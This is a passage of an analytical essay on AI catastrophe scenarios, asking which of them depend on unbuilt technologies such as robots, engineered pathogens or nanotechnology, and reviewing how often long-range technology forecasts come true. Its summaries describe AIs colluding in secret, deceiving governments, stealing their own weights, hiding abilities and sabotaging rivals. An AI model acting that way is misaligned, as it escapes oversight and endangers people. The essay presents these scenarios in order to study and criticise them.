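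Cotra suggests tracking how close AI is to doing without human workers by mapping every job it depends on, from mining to chip-making, and counting how many people those jobs still need. If that number fell rapidly, governments would know they had little time left to find out whether an AI was loyal, which the count itself wouldn't show.

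## Which current threat models still need technologies that do not exist?

In 2025 several groups published detailed accounts of how AI could cause a catastrophe. None of the main ones depends on molecular nanotechnology for the conclusion that people could lose control of AI. Those in which everyone dies usually depend on robots that can run an economy, and often on a disease that nobody has made. Warnings about what criminals could soon do with AI depend on hardly any new technology apart from better AI.

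### Help for criminals and terrorists

AI companies publish safety frameworks, which list the abilities that would make a model too dangerous to release without extra protection. The 2025 versions from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all cover help with biological or chemical weapons and the ability to automate AI research. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also set thresholds for cyberattacks, and Google DeepMind added one for large-scale manipulation. None of the three frameworks has a category for nanotechnology.

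The frameworks can leave it out because they deal with disasters much smaller than extinction. OpenAI wants to prevent "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Existing weapons could cause that much harm. A model reaches OpenAI's lower threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in making a known threat. A Japanese cult killed people with one such threat, nerve gas, on the Tokyo underground in 1995. People disagree about how much AI would help another group carry out a similar attack.

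OpenAI's higher threshold covers helping experts create a highly dangerous threat that doesn't exist yet. Even if no such threat is possible, the warning about known weapons still applies.

Nobody knows what steps building a nanofactory would take, so a company can't test whether a model could build one. It can instead test the model's ability to do research, which an AI would need in order to invent a nanofactory. The frameworks therefore cover nanotechnology indirectly, as something a very capable research system might later produce.

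### Losing control without a fight

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of the economy, politics and culture even if no AI ever planned a takeover. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers, and that need shrinks as AI fills those roles. A government that raised most of its money from AI companies, for example, would have less reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated.

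This argument requires no secret weapon. Its main premise, that AI will be able to replace people in most roles, is about AI itself. But if AI could work only through a computer, people would still do the building, nursing and repairs, and they could go on strike. They might lose much of their influence over culture and administration but keep a good deal of bargaining power. People could therefore lose much of their economic power without capable robots, but the argument has to assume such robots to conclude that people would lose all of it.

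In the only one of Critch and Tsimerman's stories where nobody intends to kill, a similar process leads to extinction. Humanoid robots become common from 2027, and some countries give them legal rights. By 2030 robots are the main producers and consumers. Landowners then find solar panels more profitable than crops, and most people starve.

Without robots, Critch and Tsimerman's scenario would stop at an early stage. Language models could still answer a company's letters and advise politicians, but they couldn't farm, fight or replace the workforce. The scenario's dates already look too early. Critch and Tsimerman suggest that robots might soon make up 2 per cent of the humanoid figures in big cities, or about 200,000 in a city of ten million people. Manufacturers now make fewer than that worldwide in a year. A 20-year delay wouldn't by itself prevent the later events, but it would give voters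 more time to protect farmland or change who owns the robots.

One of Kulveit's co-authors, writing in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, expects AI to surpass people at everything in roughly five years. The co-author thinks that humanity could then be completely disempowered and go extinct, quickly or gradually, and that this may be more likely than not. The argument about incentives supports the loss of power much better than it supports extinction, because people with no influence could still survive if feeding them cost very little, as it might in a rich automated economy.

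### What extinction adds

In April 2025 Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story with two endings. In one, the United States races China instead of slowing down to make its AI safe. The two countries' AIs secretly make a deal and build a joint successor, Consensus-1, which both governments trust. The AIs gain control by deceiving people and by being so useful that governments put them in charge, so this part of the story needs no exotic technology.

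*My response to AI 2027* (2025) quotes the scenario's description of the killing. Consensus-1 first covers prairies and ice caps with factories and solar panels for about three months. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons that spread quietly through major cities, then triggers them with a chemical spray. Drones kill most of the survivors, and robots scan the victims' brains.

The brain scans don't affect the outcome, because the victims are already dead. The biological weapons are one possible method, since an AI that owned most of the world's factories and drones could kill people in other ways, although a slower method would give them more chance to hide or resist. The robots are harder to replace, because without machines to run the factories and power stations, Consensus-1 would still depend on the people it was killing.

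*My response to AI 2027* disputes the biological attack because only one side in the story gets "AI superpowers". Defenders who had them too could detect new diseases and develop protection much faster. This objection is strong if many AIs are competing, but weaker against this ending, where the most capable AIs on both sides have joined the plot. Defenders would need AIs they could trust, or protection that works without AI, such as air filters.

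Kokotajlo and his colleagues have since changed their dates more than once, but those revisions mainly concern when AI will automate programming and research. A later date would make the ending a little easier to believe, because companies would have longer to develop robots, but the ending would still depend on them.

Critch and Tsimerman's other four stories use a wider range of technology. In one, rival states give tens of millions of drones automatic orders to strike back whenever an enemy crosses a line, and small clashes escalate into a war that kills almost everyone. Armies already use drones, so this part of the story requires only more of them and better software. However, the machines also keep fighting as the people behind them die out, which requires automated supply lines. Without those, the war would probably end while many people were still alive.

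In another story, robotics companies fight their own governments, and one company releases a lethal pathogen after secretly vaccinating its staff. Robots build and run the laboratory, which helps the company avoid detection. A human team could do the same work, though with a greater risk that somebody would talk, so the scenario requires the pathogen but not the robots.

In a third story, terrorists practise in a computer simulation of the whole world until they have "worked out all the potential issues" with their plan to kill everyone. Critch and Tsimerman never specify the weapon. Their story depends on the simulator to make a complicated plan work the first time, just as the one-week route to nanotechnology depended on calculation to replace experiments. A simulator can't reveal a problem that its makers left out, and nobody can check a simulated global attack against a real one. Without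 an accurate simulator, terrorists would still be dangerous, but their plan would have many chances to fail.

In the last story, AI systems win a war with the help of human supporters, then secretly build a robot workforce and harvest all living things, including people, as material for "carbon-based AI systems". The ending again depends on the robot workforce. The carbon-based systems provide a motive for the killing, but an AI that wanted farmland for solar panels would have a motive too.

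*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a RAND Corporation report by Michael Vermeer and colleagues, examines what an AI would have to do to cause human extinction through nuclear war, disease or climate change. They judged pandemics a bigger threat than the other two, according to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, and Vermeer called extinction possible but highly unlikely. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave about 800,000 alive. Vermeer therefore argued that an AI would have to keep working without human help after society collapsed in order to find the survivors.

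Extinction by any of the routes RAND studied would therefore require self-maintaining machines. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* replies that an AI with political control could order some people to kill others, as governments have done in past genocides. The AI would also not need to hurry, because it could keep control for as long as it liked.

The reply shows that mass killing doesn't require advanced weapons. But it assumes that the AI already has complete and lasting control, and somebody or something would still have to kill the last group of killers. An AI with centuries available could wait until it had robots that could do this. Extinction at some point after a permanent loss of control therefore depends much less on any particular technology than extinction within a few years of the first dangerous AI does.

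### Is the story of Sable only an example?

The second part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, tells the story of an AI called Sable that escapes from the company that made it. They explain in *Why did you pick this setup?*, on the book's website, that the story is an illustration and that the arguments in the first part "are what ultimately carry the case". In *Resources for Part II* they add that the story isn't a prediction. They also write in the If Anyone Builds It supplement that their expectations about nanotechnology aren't critical to the book's argument.

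One way to test this is to look at the story's plot, as summarized in SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Sable steals the file that contains its own trained network and runs it on 2,000 GPUs. It earns money, influences lobbyists and sabotages rival AI developers. It then designs a virus that feels like a mild cold and causes 12 kinds of cancer about a month later. People use every GPU they have to run a smaller version of Sable, which works out a separate cure for each patient. After six months a tenth of the world's population is dead, and the shortage of workers has ended all resistance to automation. The cancers come back a year later, and factories build humanoid robots to replace the people who die.

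Nanotechnology comes only after this. Three years after leaving the laboratory, Sable learns to redesign itself and becomes a superintelligence. It runs many tiny experiments at once and develops molecular factories in about a week. The factories multiply until their reactors produce so much heat that Sable boils the oceans to cool them.

If nanotechnology proved impossible, Sable would still control the world's medicine, computers and much of its workforce. People would still have lost control, and they would probably go on dying of cancer. The story would lose the boiling oceans and the speed of its final stage. So Yudkowsky and Soares are right that their case for disempowerment uses nanotechnology as an illustration.

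The virus and the robots are more important. The virus has to spread around the world before anyone understands it, then kill slowly enough that people keep power stations and chip factories running until the robots are ready. If the cures worked, people would have time to investigate. A designer would have to get this balance right with few or no trials on people, much like building a nanomachine without experiments. If the virus failed, Sable might still gain control through money and influence, but it would need the robots before it could let humanity die.

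Yudkowsky and Soares say that even ten or a hundred stories would have led to the same end. They list three other ways the story could begin: a breakthrough in how AI learns, a long stall followed by a new algorithm, or slow progress until AI systems working together could cut people out. These openings differ mainly in how AI becomes capable. They include little about what it would then use to win, so they don't show that the outcome is independent of technology.

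The first part of the book also makes an assumption of this kind. The page *Resources for Chapter 6* shows that the sixth chapter, "We'd Lose", addresses the objection that the technology being imagined is impossible. Regardless of the Sable story, that chapter has to answer readers who accept that an AI would have bad aims but doubt that it could ever replace human industry. The book's argument doesn't require nanotechnology, but it does require some way for an AI to overcome people physically.

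Yudkowsky and Soares compare fighting a superintelligent AI to playing against Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any person. A spectator can't predict its moves but can predict that it will win. The comparison works if both sides start with similar pieces, but a program left with only its king cannot win, however well it plays. An AI with no robots and no human allies might be in that position. Sable, the AI in their scenario, is not, because people keep giving it the means to act.

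The slow pace of the Sable story also hides how much the underlying argument relies on future technology. *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* says that the scenario was meant to be unusually slow and easy to follow. It adds that Sable could plausibly have improved itself at once, and that the plot could have jumped straight to its last chapter. In that version, Sable would use nanotechnology to defeat humanity rather than develop it afterwards. Without nanotechnology or something equally fast, Sable could not win suddenly, even if its intelligence increased suddenly.

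Yudkowsky and Soares also argue in the supplement that the first AI to have nanotechnology would need a lead of only months to destroy every competitor, human or artificial. They cite a calculation by Robert Freitas in which replicators living on sunlight and air consume all life on Earth in less than three days. They admit that its assumptions err in both directions and that the true figure might be three hours or thirty days. If no technology gives such an advantage, other AIs have time to catch up. Sable has to sabotage its rivals to hold them back, and it cannot reach some military laboratories.

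The story also gives Sable abilities that AI did not have in 2025. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists long-term memory, reasoning in strings of numbers instead of words, and a single mind spread across 200,000 GPUs. The channel's video of the story mostly replaces these with a larger version of an ordinary language model, which the channel thinks might be enough. The mathematics in the story is no longer fictional. Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis but chooses not to, to avoid attention, and Levent Alpöge and Claude proved it in November 2026. But nobody has a humanoid robot that can run a power station.

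### Assuming a technology or predicting it

Critch and Tsimerman assume that the robots in their story become common in 2027, without arguing that they will. This is reasonable when the aim is to show what could happen. Other writers predict that AI will invent the technology their threat models need, so they need an argument that it can.

In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares predict that a superintelligence would most likely find some technology at least as powerful as nanotechnology, after which "humanity just loses". They are more confident about this than about any particular invention. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?* they call all the technologies in Sable's last chapter speculative, including its artificial ribosomes, but think it is easier to predict that a superintelligence would get close to the limits of physics. That may be true given enough time,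 but it doesn't show how soon the AI would get there, and a quick victory depends on that.

Forethought gives a more detailed argument in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). It predicts that once AI does as much research as people do, the world could see a century of technological progress in ten years. It estimates that this would require total research effort to grow about 600-fold over the decade. In its conservative scenario, AI's research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold over the decade. That would be more than enough even if slow experiments meant that ten or twenty times as much thinking was needed.

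Forethought then lists four destructive technologies that might result: new biological weapons, swarms of tiny drones, much larger nuclear arsenals, and atomically precise manufacturing. In 2000, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to arrive before AI and wanted AI to protect people from it. In Forethought's scenario, AI comes first and nanotechnology is one of the dangers it creates, even if the AI does exactly what its owners want.

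The prediction of a century of progress gives only limited support to the prediction of nanotechnology. Forethought answers the objection that experiments are slow by pointing out that the century of progress is an average across fields, so mathematics and computer science could advance rapidly even if medicine did not advance at all. By the same reasoning, the world could make a century of progress without developing nanotechnology, which requires a great many experiments.

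Forethought also defines atomically precise manufacturing broadly enough to include the molecular machinery of living cells, so some form of it is certainly possible. But a laboratory that redesigned a ribosome would be much closer to making a new biological weapon, which is already on the list, than to building one of Drexler's factories.

Forethought argues that rapid progress would raise the risk of a global catastrophe for many years. That conclusion hardly depends on this item, because any of the other three technologies could raise the risk. Simple drones of the right size already exist, and Forethought calculates that one for every person on Earth would fit in a large aircraft hangar. Using them would be harder than storing them, since each drone would have to reach a particular person on a very small battery. Larger nuclear arsenals need no new science, but building them on the scale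 Forethought has in mind would take the rapid industrial growth it expects from robots.

Forethought treats AI takeover as a separate danger and refers readers elsewhere for the full case. It also warns about takeover by people. Dictators today need soldiers and officials who could turn against them, but a dictator with a loyal army of robots and drones would not need them. This conclusion also does not depend on nanotechnology, but it is much weaker without capable robots.

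### Could smarter people make AI safe?

Proposed remedies can also depend on technology that hasn't been built. Forethought recommends defending against biological weapons with protective equipment, better disease tracking and ultraviolet lamps that kill germs indoors, all of which exist. It also suggests that AI "treaty bots" might one day enforce agreements between countries, but governments can't rely on those yet.

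Yudkowsky and Soares place much of their hope in making people more intelligent. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, they argue that today's researchers are nowhere near solving the alignment problem, which is how to give an AI the aims its makers intend. They compare these researchers to alchemists, who could not tell a real understanding of metals from an imagined one. In their view, people "one or two steps" beyond Einstein might notice when they were fooling themselves. Such people would also start with ordinary human feelings, whereas an AI clever enough to solve the problem would already be clever enough to be dangerous.

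This is the same hope that some people had for brain emulation, but it doesn't require anyone to copy a brain. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, a page on the book's website for scientists and funders, links to work on several methods. Most involve choosing embryos by their genes or editing those genes. Others would edit genes in an adult's brain or connect the brain to a computer. To choose embryos, scientists need to know only which genes go with higher intelligence, not how the brain produces it. Companies already sell tests that rank embryos in this way, but no method comes close to producing people more capable than Einstein.

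The embryo methods are also slow. A commenter on *New cause area*, a proposal to fund this work, points out that an enhanced child born today would not be doing research for at least 20 to 25 years. The commenter is only partly convinced by the proposal's answer that bringing enhancement forward by ten years would still reduce the risk if dangerous AI were 40 or 50 years away. An online *FAQ* by a supporter accepts that the objection is true "to an extent". Methods for adults would avoid the wait but are more speculative.

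Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to halt the development of more powerful AI first, and they don't claim that enhancement could win a race against it. They think the enhanced researchers would then need years or decades. If scientists took 10 years to develop a safe method, the enhanced children took 20 years to grow up and train, and their research took another 10, the halt would have to last 40 years. With a 2 per cent chance of collapsing each year, it would have about a 45 per cent chance of lasting that long. At 5 per cent a year, the chance would be about 13 per cent. A method that worked on adults would cut the wait to 20 years and raise these figures to 67 and 36 per cent.

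*HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) argues for enhancement more generally. It claims that making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk of human extinction, and that today's level of intelligence is unlikely to be exactly the best one, so making people more intelligent would probably reduce the risk. The first claim is the weak point. If superintelligent AI is the greatest danger, a less intelligent humanity might be safer because it would take longer to build such an AI. Smarter people could speed up dangerous research as well as safety research. A halt to AI development largely removes this problem, which is another reason the remedy depends on one.

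Enhanced researchers could also misuse their position. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that people might reasonably fear a power grab, and suggest choosing people who are visibly kind, enhancing them slowly and giving them well-designed institutions. These precautions are sensible, but nobody has tried them on people much more intelligent than their supervisors.

Yudkowsky and Soares call the whole plan very uncertain and say it is one of several that deserve investment. They also say that people who reject it can still join them in calling for a halt. They are right, because the case for a halt depends on the danger of AI, not on what happens afterwards. But *HIA and X-risk part 1* reports that Yudkowsky regards enhancement as a main way out, or even the main one, once a halt is in place. If enhancement fails and nothing replaces it, governments would have to maintain the halt indefinitely.

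### The accounts compared

The table treats a technology as unbuilt if nobody has made it in the form the account needs.

| Account or remedy | Unbuilt technology | Its part | Assumed or predicted | What survives without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety frameworks (2025) | New biological or chemical threats, at OpenAI's higher threshold | Means of attack | Neither: companies test for the ability to help | Warnings about known weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research |
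| *Gradual Disempowerment* | Robots that can replace most physical workers | Means of replacing people | Predicted as part of AI progress | A large loss of influence, but not a complete one |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Robot economy; pathogens triggered by a spray | Means of surviving without people and of killing them | Predicted | Loss of control; extinction by 2030 fails without the robots |
| Critch and Tsimerman | Capable robots in most stories; a pathogen in one; a world simulator in another | Means of replacing or killing people | Assumed | Serious conflict and loss of power; most of the extinctions fail |
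| RAND's extinction report | Machines that keep AI running without people | Means of finishing off survivors | Neither: RAND asked what AI would need | Mass death, but probably not extinction |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Engineered virus and humanoid robots; nanotechnology later | Means of taking control and of replacing people | Assumed in the story; nanotechnology or something as powerful predicted in the supplement | Without nanotechnology, loss of control and probably a slower extinction; without robots, only loss of control |
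| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | Atomically precise manufacturing, among other weapons | A danger that AI research creates | Predicted | Nearly all of it, if AI still speeds up other research |
| Human enhancement | Ways to make people much more intelligent | Remedy | Hoped for; its supporters call it very uncertain | The case for a halt, but not the main plan for ending one |

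## What do failed technology forecasts say about new ones?

Many current threat models include a forecast that people or AI will develop something nobody has yet built. People have made such forecasts for decades, and in most of the long lists that researchers have scored, fewer than half came true. This record is a good reason to distrust confident dates, but a weaker reason to expect AI to disappoint, because forecasters with excellent records have recently expected far too little of it.

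### Should Yudkowsky's early misses count against him?

*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) uses the failed nanotechnology forecast to argue that people should trust Yudkowsky's estimate of AI risk no more than that of any other clever person who has studied the subject for a long time. By then Yudkowsky publicly treated death from AI as almost certain. Garfinkel put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century in the low-to-mid single digits, in percent, and worried that newcomers were adopting Yudkowsky's certainty because of who he was.

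Garfinkel calls two of his examples fairly clear-cut. In 1999, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and expected people to destroy themselves with it unless superintelligence came first. In 2001, he apparently expected his small team's AI to surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". Garfinkel thinks the nanotechnology forecast closely resembles Yudkowsky's later view of AI, because both times Yudkowsky was far more confident than most people that a new technology would soon kill everyone.

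Another example comes from Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, in which he pictured a small team having a few deep insights and building a self-reprogramming AI in a basement. When Hanson raised the idea of the economy growing by twenty orders of magnitude in a week, Yudkowsky said this didn't sound right, except perhaps at the very end, once the AI had nanotechnology. He was wrong about the basement, because today's leading models take enormous amounts of computing power to train. Nobody has yet been able to test his claim about speed.

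Garfinkel called his examples "cherry-picked" and wrote that a fuller survey would make Yudkowsky look better. He thought the selection was fair because Yudkowsky often draws attention to his own successes. The list is useful to admirers who have heard only about those successes, but a list of failures can't be used to calculate how often Yudkowsky was right. The two clear-cut misses may also be partly the same mistake, since Yudkowsky based the target date for AI in his 2000 plan on the nanotechnology deadline.

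Readers strongly defended Yudkowsky, who was about twenty in 1999 and has since disowned his early work. One compared the criticism to digging up somebody's old school essays, and pointed out that critics could use these opinions against him only because he had been honest enough to write them down. The 2001 forecast also included the caveat that it was "only a guess" and depended heavily on funding.

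Garfinkel replied that Yudkowsky had held this opinion seriously, having thought about it for years and helped found an institute partly because of it. A disowned forecast is still part of the forecaster's record, though it matters whether the forecaster has corrected the thinking behind it. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky recalled his 1999 dates and said that almost nobody was putting probability distributions on forecasts at the time. But he did so himself in his plan of 2000, which gave a wide range of dates for nanotechnology that was still too early.

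The most ambitious defence came from Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, who argued that Yudkowsky saw the importance of AI risk very early and worked out many of the arguments that other researchers now accept. In Ngo's view, most people with cleaner records have never made a big claim, so a mixed record is "the price of entry" for original work. Ngo would correct for Yudkowsky's overconfidence but still give his views a good deal of weight. If Yudkowsky is 90 per cent sure of a claim and every other researcher gives it 10 per cent, then halving his figure to 45 per cent and weighting it at 30 per cent, with the others' figure at 70 per cent, produces 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.1, or about 20 per cent, twice the other researchers' estimate.

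That result depends on the 30 per cent weight, which Ngo and Garfinkel disagree about. With a weight of 3 per cent, it would be 11 per cent. Garfinkel accepted that Yudkowsky is unusually original but replied that this doesn't make his probabilities accurate, and people making decisions need accurate ones. Another reader gave the example of work to prevent a pandemic from causing extinction, which helps only if AI doesn't kill everyone. If AI has a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone, the work could matter in half of possible futures, but if the chance is 99.99 per cent, it could matter in only one in 10,000.

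Garfinkel is more convincing on this part of the argument. Yudkowsky was early about AI, which is a good reason to study his arguments, but it does little to support a figure close to 100 per cent.

### How often do long-range forecasts come true?

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser 2016) describes how eight experts later rated each forecast on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What?", as in "What were they thinking?" On their average ratings, about 45 per cent of the forecasts were accurate. The highest-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication and widespread business use of computers, while the lowest-rated included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

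For *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), Karnofsky asked the research group Arb to score predictions from the non-fiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He wanted to study people who were not famous for having been right about the future, and these three are known for their fiction. Among predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead, Asimov and Clarke got a little under half right and Heinlein about a third. In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 people would read documents on the screens of their phones, but he wrongly expected vehicles to travel a foot or two above the ground.

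Professional futurists did much worse in Dan Luu's *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, which assessed people from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. Luu rated Kurzweil's predictions 7 per cent accurate, the physicist Michio Kaku's 3 per cent and the business writer Patrick Dixon's 10 per cent. Luu could not give several others a useful score because their predictions were too vague or concerned dates too far ahead.

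Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, assessed him more favourably. Armstrong divided the predictions for 2009 in one of Kurzweil's 1999 books into 172 statements and asked volunteers to judge them. Nine volunteers he recruited directly chose "true" or "weakly true" in 42 per cent of their judgements, and a second group, recruited through a volunteering website, did so in 30 per cent. Armstrong later repeated the exercise with Kurzweil's predictions for 2019. Slashdot reported that 24 per cent of these were true or weakly true and 52 per cent were simply false.

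| Forecasts | Number | Who scored them | Judged right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener, for 2000 | 100 | Eight experts | About 45% |
| Asimov, 30 years ahead or more | 52 | Arb | 44% |
| Clarke, 30 years ahead or more | 277 | Arb | 47% |
| Heinlein, 30 years ahead or more | 60 | Arb | 32% |
| Kurzweil, for 2009 | 172 | Two groups of volunteers | 42% and 30% |
| Kurzweil, for 2019 | 105 | 34 volunteers | 24% |
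| Kurzweil, from a list on Wikipedia | Not stated | Luu | 7% |

### Why the scores disagree

Kurzweil claimed that 102 of his 108 predictions were right, or 94 per cent. The gap between that and 7 per cent is partly due to different lists of predictions and partly to how strictly people score them. For example, he predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first half false and the second half true. Kurzweil scores 50 per cent on that passage if it counts as two predictions, but zero if the whole passage has to be right.

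Finding and scoring predictions takes judgement, even under fixed rules. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had AI models find and score the predictions in one of Asimov's newspaper articles, using roughly Arb's rules. The model and Arb gave the same score to seven of the ten predictions that both had found, and the model was generally harsher. It also found between 12 and 17 predictions in the same article, depending on the run.

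Many old forecasts are too vague to score fairly. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) quotes a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no standard for how accurate they had to be. Another forecast from that year was for "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, but it is unclear whether a program that could only pass an IQ test would count.

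A score also means little unless readers know how hard the predictions were. Heinlein, for example, got credit for predicting that nobody would invent time travel. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100 per cent in Luu's review, mostly by making very cautious predictions and betting against other people's rash ones. Arb tried to deal with this by rating difficulty. But of the 389 predictions it judged that were clearly right or wrong, only 18 were like the nanotechnology forecasts in being difficult, purely about technology and tied to a definite date. Eleven of those came true, which is surprisingly good, but 18 predictions by three writers are far too few to give a general rate.

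Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a good record. Karnofsky asks whether thoughtful people can make interesting predictions that have a reasonable chance of being right, and by that standard 45 per cent is respectable. Muehlhauser asks whether the forecasters were as accurate as they expected to be. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of their list. If they meant that they expected about that share to come true, they were hugely overconfident. The same record can therefore justify listening to a forecaster's ideas while ignoring the stated confidence.

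Karnofsky also has a stake in the answer, because he has argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history. He thinks current AI forecasts deserve more trust than Asimov's, since forecasters now spend thousands of hours on them and state probabilities. More effort probably helps, but nobody has yet scored enough long-range forecasts made this way to find out how much.

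### Which forecasts do people remember?

Muehlhauser found that most arguments about long-range forecasting rely on hand-picked stories, with optimists listing predictions that now look brilliant and pessimists listing embarrassing ones. Luu avoided hand-picking the futurists by using somebody else's list, and Karnofsky by choosing writers who were famous for something other than their predictions. But Luu chose the more successful forecasters from memory, including Bill Gates and other early leaders of Microsoft. Luu concluded that deep knowledge of a subject and learning from past errors improve forecasts. That is plausible, but people may remember these forecasters because they were right, and forget others who knew just as much and were wrong.

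A long list of failed extinction forecasts is less reassuring than it seems, because nobody would be left to look back at one that came true. This selection effect doesn't excuse the nanotechnology forecast, because people can also check whether the technology arrived.

Studies of track records can contain mistakes too. In 2012 Armstrong and Kaj Sotala reported that AI experts' predictions about AI were indistinguishable from those of other people, which suggested that expertise didn't help. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this finding to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed.

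### The opposite mistake about AI

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament for 169 people. Some were experts on subjects such as AI, climate change and nuclear weapons, and others were "superforecasters", who have excellent records at predicting events over months or a few years. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports on the first 38 questions with known answers. Both groups had thought it unlikely that AI would do as well as it did.

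| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| A gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

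Participants underestimated progress in AI but were too optimistic about climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. The experts' median forecast for how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air that year was 60 times too high. Marking down every forecast of technical progress equally would have improved the participants' forecasts on climate technology but made those on AI even worse.

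The four AI results all depended on how fast language models improved, so they shouldn't be counted as four separate mistakes. But other people have also been too cautious. Scott Aaronson's guess in 2008 was too late by centuries or millennia, and Ajeya Cotra's date of 2052 now looks too late. Earlier forecasters often predicted advances too soon, as Yudkowsky did with 2010, so we can't assume that the next AI forecast will be too cautious.

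Progress in software is also a poor guide to progress in machines. A reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* thought that Kurzweil had done much better on software than on hardware and biology, and the tournament's forecasters were too pessimistic about AI but too optimistic about chemical plants. The pattern is loose, but it matters for threat models that need robots or molecular factories. AI winning mathematics medals years earlier than forecast is a reason to expect more capable AI soon, but it does not show that robots able to maintain a power station will also arrive early.

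The tournament offers little help in deciding whose view of AI risk to trust. Participants who did well on the short-term questions were no more or less worried about long-term risks than those who did badly.

### What a missed date is evidence about

A missed date may reflect badly on the forecaster, but only to the extent that other informed people knew better. In 1999 Yudkowsky believed that Drexler expected nanotechnology in about 2013, so his guess of 2010 was only three years earlier. He got the date wrong largely because he trusted Drexler, the field's leading advocate.

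Yudkowsky's nanotechnology forecast has also been tested less fully than Garfinkel's comparison suggests. Yudkowsky predicted that nanotechnology would come soon and that people would probably destroy the world with it. The first prediction failed, but nobody can test the second without the technology. His view of AI has the same two parts, and the main dispute is now about the second, whether superintelligence would kill everyone. His mistake about when nanotechnology would arrive is weak evidence on that question, though it does show that he was once willing to plan his life around a poorly supported deadline.

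Some forecasts fail because their method is faulty, and everyone who uses that method should then be less confident. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to human life expectancy every year, and predicted that within a decade it would add more than a year annually. Luu points out that the real gain was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, so Kurzweil had exaggerated the trend before extending it. Dixon saw the price of telephone lines falling and predicted that homes would have a great many lines by 2005.

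Extending a trend sometimes works. In the 2022 tournament, a simple rule that continued existing trends did better than the typical participant, partly because many questions concerned things that change slowly. The method is much riskier over decades, or when the forecaster has no measured trend. In 1999, Yudkowsky cited microscopes that could move single atoms as a sign that nanotechnology was close, although no one had measured how fast such experiments were turning into working machines. People make the same leap today if they see a robot fold a shirt and conclude that robots will soon run factories.

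A missed forecast can also mean that the technology is harder than people thought, but only if somebody made a serious attempt to build it. The Human Brain Project was such an attempt, so its failure to produce a working model of a human brain is good evidence that the task is very hard. The missed dates for molecular manufacturing are weaker evidence of difficulty, because for most of that time nobody funded a large programme to build Drexler's machines. They show that forecasters expected more investment than the field received. The slow progress of the well-funded project in Ottawa is better evidence that the chemistry is hard.

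The distinction matters because an AI with money could fund a neglected project but would still face the difficult chemistry. Past forecasters seldom made it easy to tell neglect from difficulty. *Futurism's Track Record*, which gives one reader's impressions of many old predictions rather than a survey, finds that futurists have been fairly good at judging what would become possible but too optimistic about when. Some of the late technologies were probably harder to build than expected, and others probably lacked support. Yudkowsky did say in 2001 that the date in his forecast depended on funding, but he did not say in that passage how much money the project would need, so we can't tell from the forecast's failure whether the team lacked money or ideas.

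## How should a claim that rests on an unbuilt technology be discounted?

Someone who comes to doubt that molecular nanotechnology will ever work should lower their estimate of AI risk, but only by the part of the risk that depends on nanotechnology. To find that part, they need to estimate how likely the technology is, and how large the risk would be with it and without it. All three estimates will be rough, but writing them down shows which one matters most.

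### The formula

Call the technology T, and assume that somebody has built a superintelligence. The risk of catastrophe is then:

risk = P(T) × (risk with T) + P(not T) × (risk without T)

P(T) is the probability that T becomes available, and P(not T) is the probability that it doesn't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that T has a 20 per cent chance, and that the risk is 50 per cent with T and 15 per cent without it:

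0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.10 + 0.12 = 0.22

If a chemist then proves that T is impossible, the risk falls from 22 to 15 per cent, or by about a third. But if T were the only way an AI could win, the risk would start at 10 per cent and the proof would reduce it to zero.

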